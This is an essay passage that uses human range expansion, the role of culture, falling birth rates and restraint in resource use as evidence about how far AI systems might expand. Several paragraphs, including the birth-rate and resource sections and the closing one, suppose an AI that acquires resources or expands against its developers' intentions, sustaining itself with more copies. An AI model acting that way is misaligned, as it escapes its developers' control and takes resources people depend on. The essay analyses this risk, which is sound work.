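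In *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion by more than two orders of magnitude*, Perreault (2026) compared the ranges of nearly 6,000 mammal species with the ages, sizes and numbers of species in their family groups. He estimated that a typical group of mammals, adapting mainly through its genes, would take 88 million years to spread as far as humans have, and would have split into about 2,200 species by then. Humans did it in about 300,000 years and are still a single species.

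But people spent most of those 300,000 years in Africa, and the few early groups that left did not last. *Environmental conditions associated with initial northern expansion of anatomically modern humans* dates early *Homo sapiens* to about 210,000 years ago in Europe, 177,000 in south-western Asia, and 100,000 to 80,000 in China. These groups contributed little or nothing to the DNA of people who live outside Africa today. Invasion biologists would say they were introduced but probably never established. Some may have been too small to survive a run of bad luck, as many founding populations are.

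Hallett and colleagues looked for a change that preceded the successful dispersal out of Africa. They collected 479 dated layers from archaeological sites across Africa and matched each with a reconstruction of the climate at the time. They then compared a statistical model in which people always lived in the same range of conditions with one in which that range could change. The second model fitted clearly better in 91 of 100 random samples of the data. From about 70,000 years ago, people moved increasingly into the forests of West and Central Africa and into deserts. Those who left Africa about 50,000 years ago were therefore used to a much wider range of conditions than earlier groups.

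It is less clear why people started living in harsher places. Hallett and colleagues doubt that one invention or a sudden rise in intelligence was responsible. They start from a theory that people settle poor land once good land becomes crowded. If that is what happened, people may have been able to live in forests and deserts much earlier but had no need to. Old campsites show where people lived, but they can't easily show whether people lacked the ability or the motive to live elsewhere. In either case, people spread quickly after the long delay, from one continent to nearly all of them in less than 40,000 years.

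### Intelligence, cooperation or culture?

Boyd and colleagues think individual intelligence is nowhere near sufficient to explain this success, although a popular explanation is that people are clever enough to work out how to live almost anywhere. In 1845 the British explorer Sir John Franklin set out to find a sea route through the Canadian Arctic. Ice trapped his expedition near King William Island, and all 129 men died, mainly from starvation and scurvy. The Inuit have lived in the region for at least 700 years, as Boyd points out in *Culture*. When the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903, he asked the local Inuit to teach him how to make skin clothing and hunt seals, and his crew survived.

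The comparison is a little unfair to Franklin's men. Marean puts a typical band of hunter-gatherers at about 25 people, so the expedition had about five times as many people to feed, and lead from tinned food may have poisoned some of the men.

The loss of skills among the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland is harder to explain in other ways. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of the older people who knew how to make kayaks, fishing spears and bows. The survivors remembered these tools but couldn't recreate them. They went without them for about 40 years, while their numbers fell, until Inuit from Baffin Island brought the skills back.

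Marean gives more credit to cooperation between unrelated people, which he thinks evolved when groups fought over rich shellfish beds on the South African coast. He also credits light projectile weapons. His team found small stone blades from about 71,000 years ago that people may have used in such weapons. But Hallett and colleagues note that complex weapons have a long history in Africa, so it is unclear why they would have made the difference only then.

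These explanations are hard to separate. Perreault's estimate shows how unusual the human expansion was, but not which human ability caused it. In Scientific American's *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain*, the psychologist Alex Mesoudi says he thinks culture was probably a key factor, but that the cause could also be cooperation, language, individual intellect or some combination.

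The explanations may also reinforce each other. *The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* describes a theory in which large populations keep and accumulate more skills, and those skills support larger populations. A population can settle into one of two states, small with few skills or large with many. This could help explain why our species seemed unremarkable for so long, and it resembles the population threshold in Crawley and Tanaka's model.

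Humans also reached their range as many local groups, each with its own skills. Kalahari hunter-gatherers might struggle to survive in Greenland, as might the Inuit in the Kalahari. According to *Diversity begets diversity in mammal species and human cultures*, the average mammal species has a range nearly 250 times as large as that of the average group of people who share a language and culture.

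If culture matters this much, AI systems may be able to expand more than their individual ability suggests. A model trained on a large part of what people have written starts with far more local knowledge than Franklin had, and a backup can prevent the kind of loss of knowledge the Polar Inuit suffered. But written instructions leave a lot out. The Polar Inuit couldn't build a kayak even though they knew what it was for and what it looked like.

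### Falling birth rates

Rich countries have mostly had low birth rates for the past half-century, though we might expect them to have the highest if people expanded whenever they could. Births fell below replacement level, the number needed to keep a population steady without immigration, in Northern America in 1972 and in Europe in 1975, according to Pew Research Center. In South Korea, women now have 0.8 children each on average, even after a small rise in 2025 (The Korea Times, *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025*, 2026). At that rate, 100 people would have about 40 children and 16 grandchildren.

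The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think global fertility has probably fallen below the replacement rate. They expect the population to peak at about nine billion around 2056, roughly 30 years earlier than the United Nations projects, as Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. Wealth can't be the whole explanation, because the recent fall has been mainly in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer women, according to their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026).

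Small families don't seem to leave more descendants in the long run. *Small family size increases the wealth of descendants but reduces evolutionary success* (Royal Society, 2012) reports that having few children made a person's descendants richer for up to four generations but reduced their number. The review *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* also concludes that modern low fertility is unlikely to maximise reproductive success.

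Natural selection favoured reproduction throughout human history, yet many people who could afford large families choose to have one child or none. This is good evidence that a process can reward spreading for a very long time and still produce agents that don't pursue it as a goal. An AI system trained with rewards for acquiring resources might similarly stop pursuing them once its circumstances changed. The same mismatch between what training rewards and the system's goals could also produce an AI that expands against its developers' intentions.

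The decline in births may not last, because groups that keep having large families will make up a growing share of the population. If 1% of people belong to a group that doubles every generation while the rest of the population shrinks by a quarter, the group becomes a majority after five generations. But this happens only if the children stay in the group and have large families themselves.

### Empty places and distant resources

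People have also not settled some places they can easily reach. Antarctica has research stations but no permanent population. In 1963 a team led by Jacques Cousteau lived for a month in a shelter ten metres down in the Red Sea, and more than 60 years later nobody has settled the sea floor. Antarctic stations rely on supplies from elsewhere, as Cousteau's shelter did, so it is doubtful whether either place is in the human niche. With enough money, people could perhaps support themselves there, but living almost anywhere else is cheaper and more pleasant.

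This is weak evidence of restraint because people take resources from far beyond where they live. Towns and cities cover only about 1% of the world's habitable land, but farms cover nearly half. Fishing fleets work thousands of kilometres from shore, and oil companies drill into the sea floor. Falling birth rates are also weak evidence, since a couple with one child can use more energy and land than a poorer couple with six. An AI system could likewise acquire many resources without running many copies, so counting copies might badly understate its expansion.

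Better evidence of restraint would be resources that people could profitably take but don't. Governments agreed in 1991 to ban mining in Antarctica, and they have declared about a sixth of the world's land protected. Some of this was real restraint, but much of it gave up little profit, because mining in Antarctica would be very expensive and protected areas tend to be on land that is poor for farming.

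### One species as evidence

A single species is a very small sample, and we would probably not be studying this one if it had stayed in a corner of Africa. Suppose ten planets each produce one species with general intelligence, able to handle almost any kind of problem. Nine of these species never number more than a million, and the tenth spreads across its planet and reaches eight billion. About 99.9% of all these intelligent beings would belong to the tenth species, so nearly all of them would see that their own species had expanded everywhere, even though only one species in ten had done so.

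One could reply that people are the only living species with general intelligence, so no amount of evidence from toads and starlings can replace the human case when the question is about a system that plans. This is a good reason to take the human case seriously. It shows that a species able to plan, share knowledge and change its surroundings can reach nearly every land habitat, and that this can be disastrous for other species. But one case can't show how often such a species would do so.

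Other kinds of human make the sample slightly larger. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours but never spread beyond Eurasia, though perhaps they lacked some ability that our ancestors had. The early groups of *Homo sapiens* that left Africa are a closer comparison because they belonged to the same species as the people who later succeeded, yet they also failed. An AI model might similarly fail to sustain itself one year and succeed a few years later with better tools or more copies.
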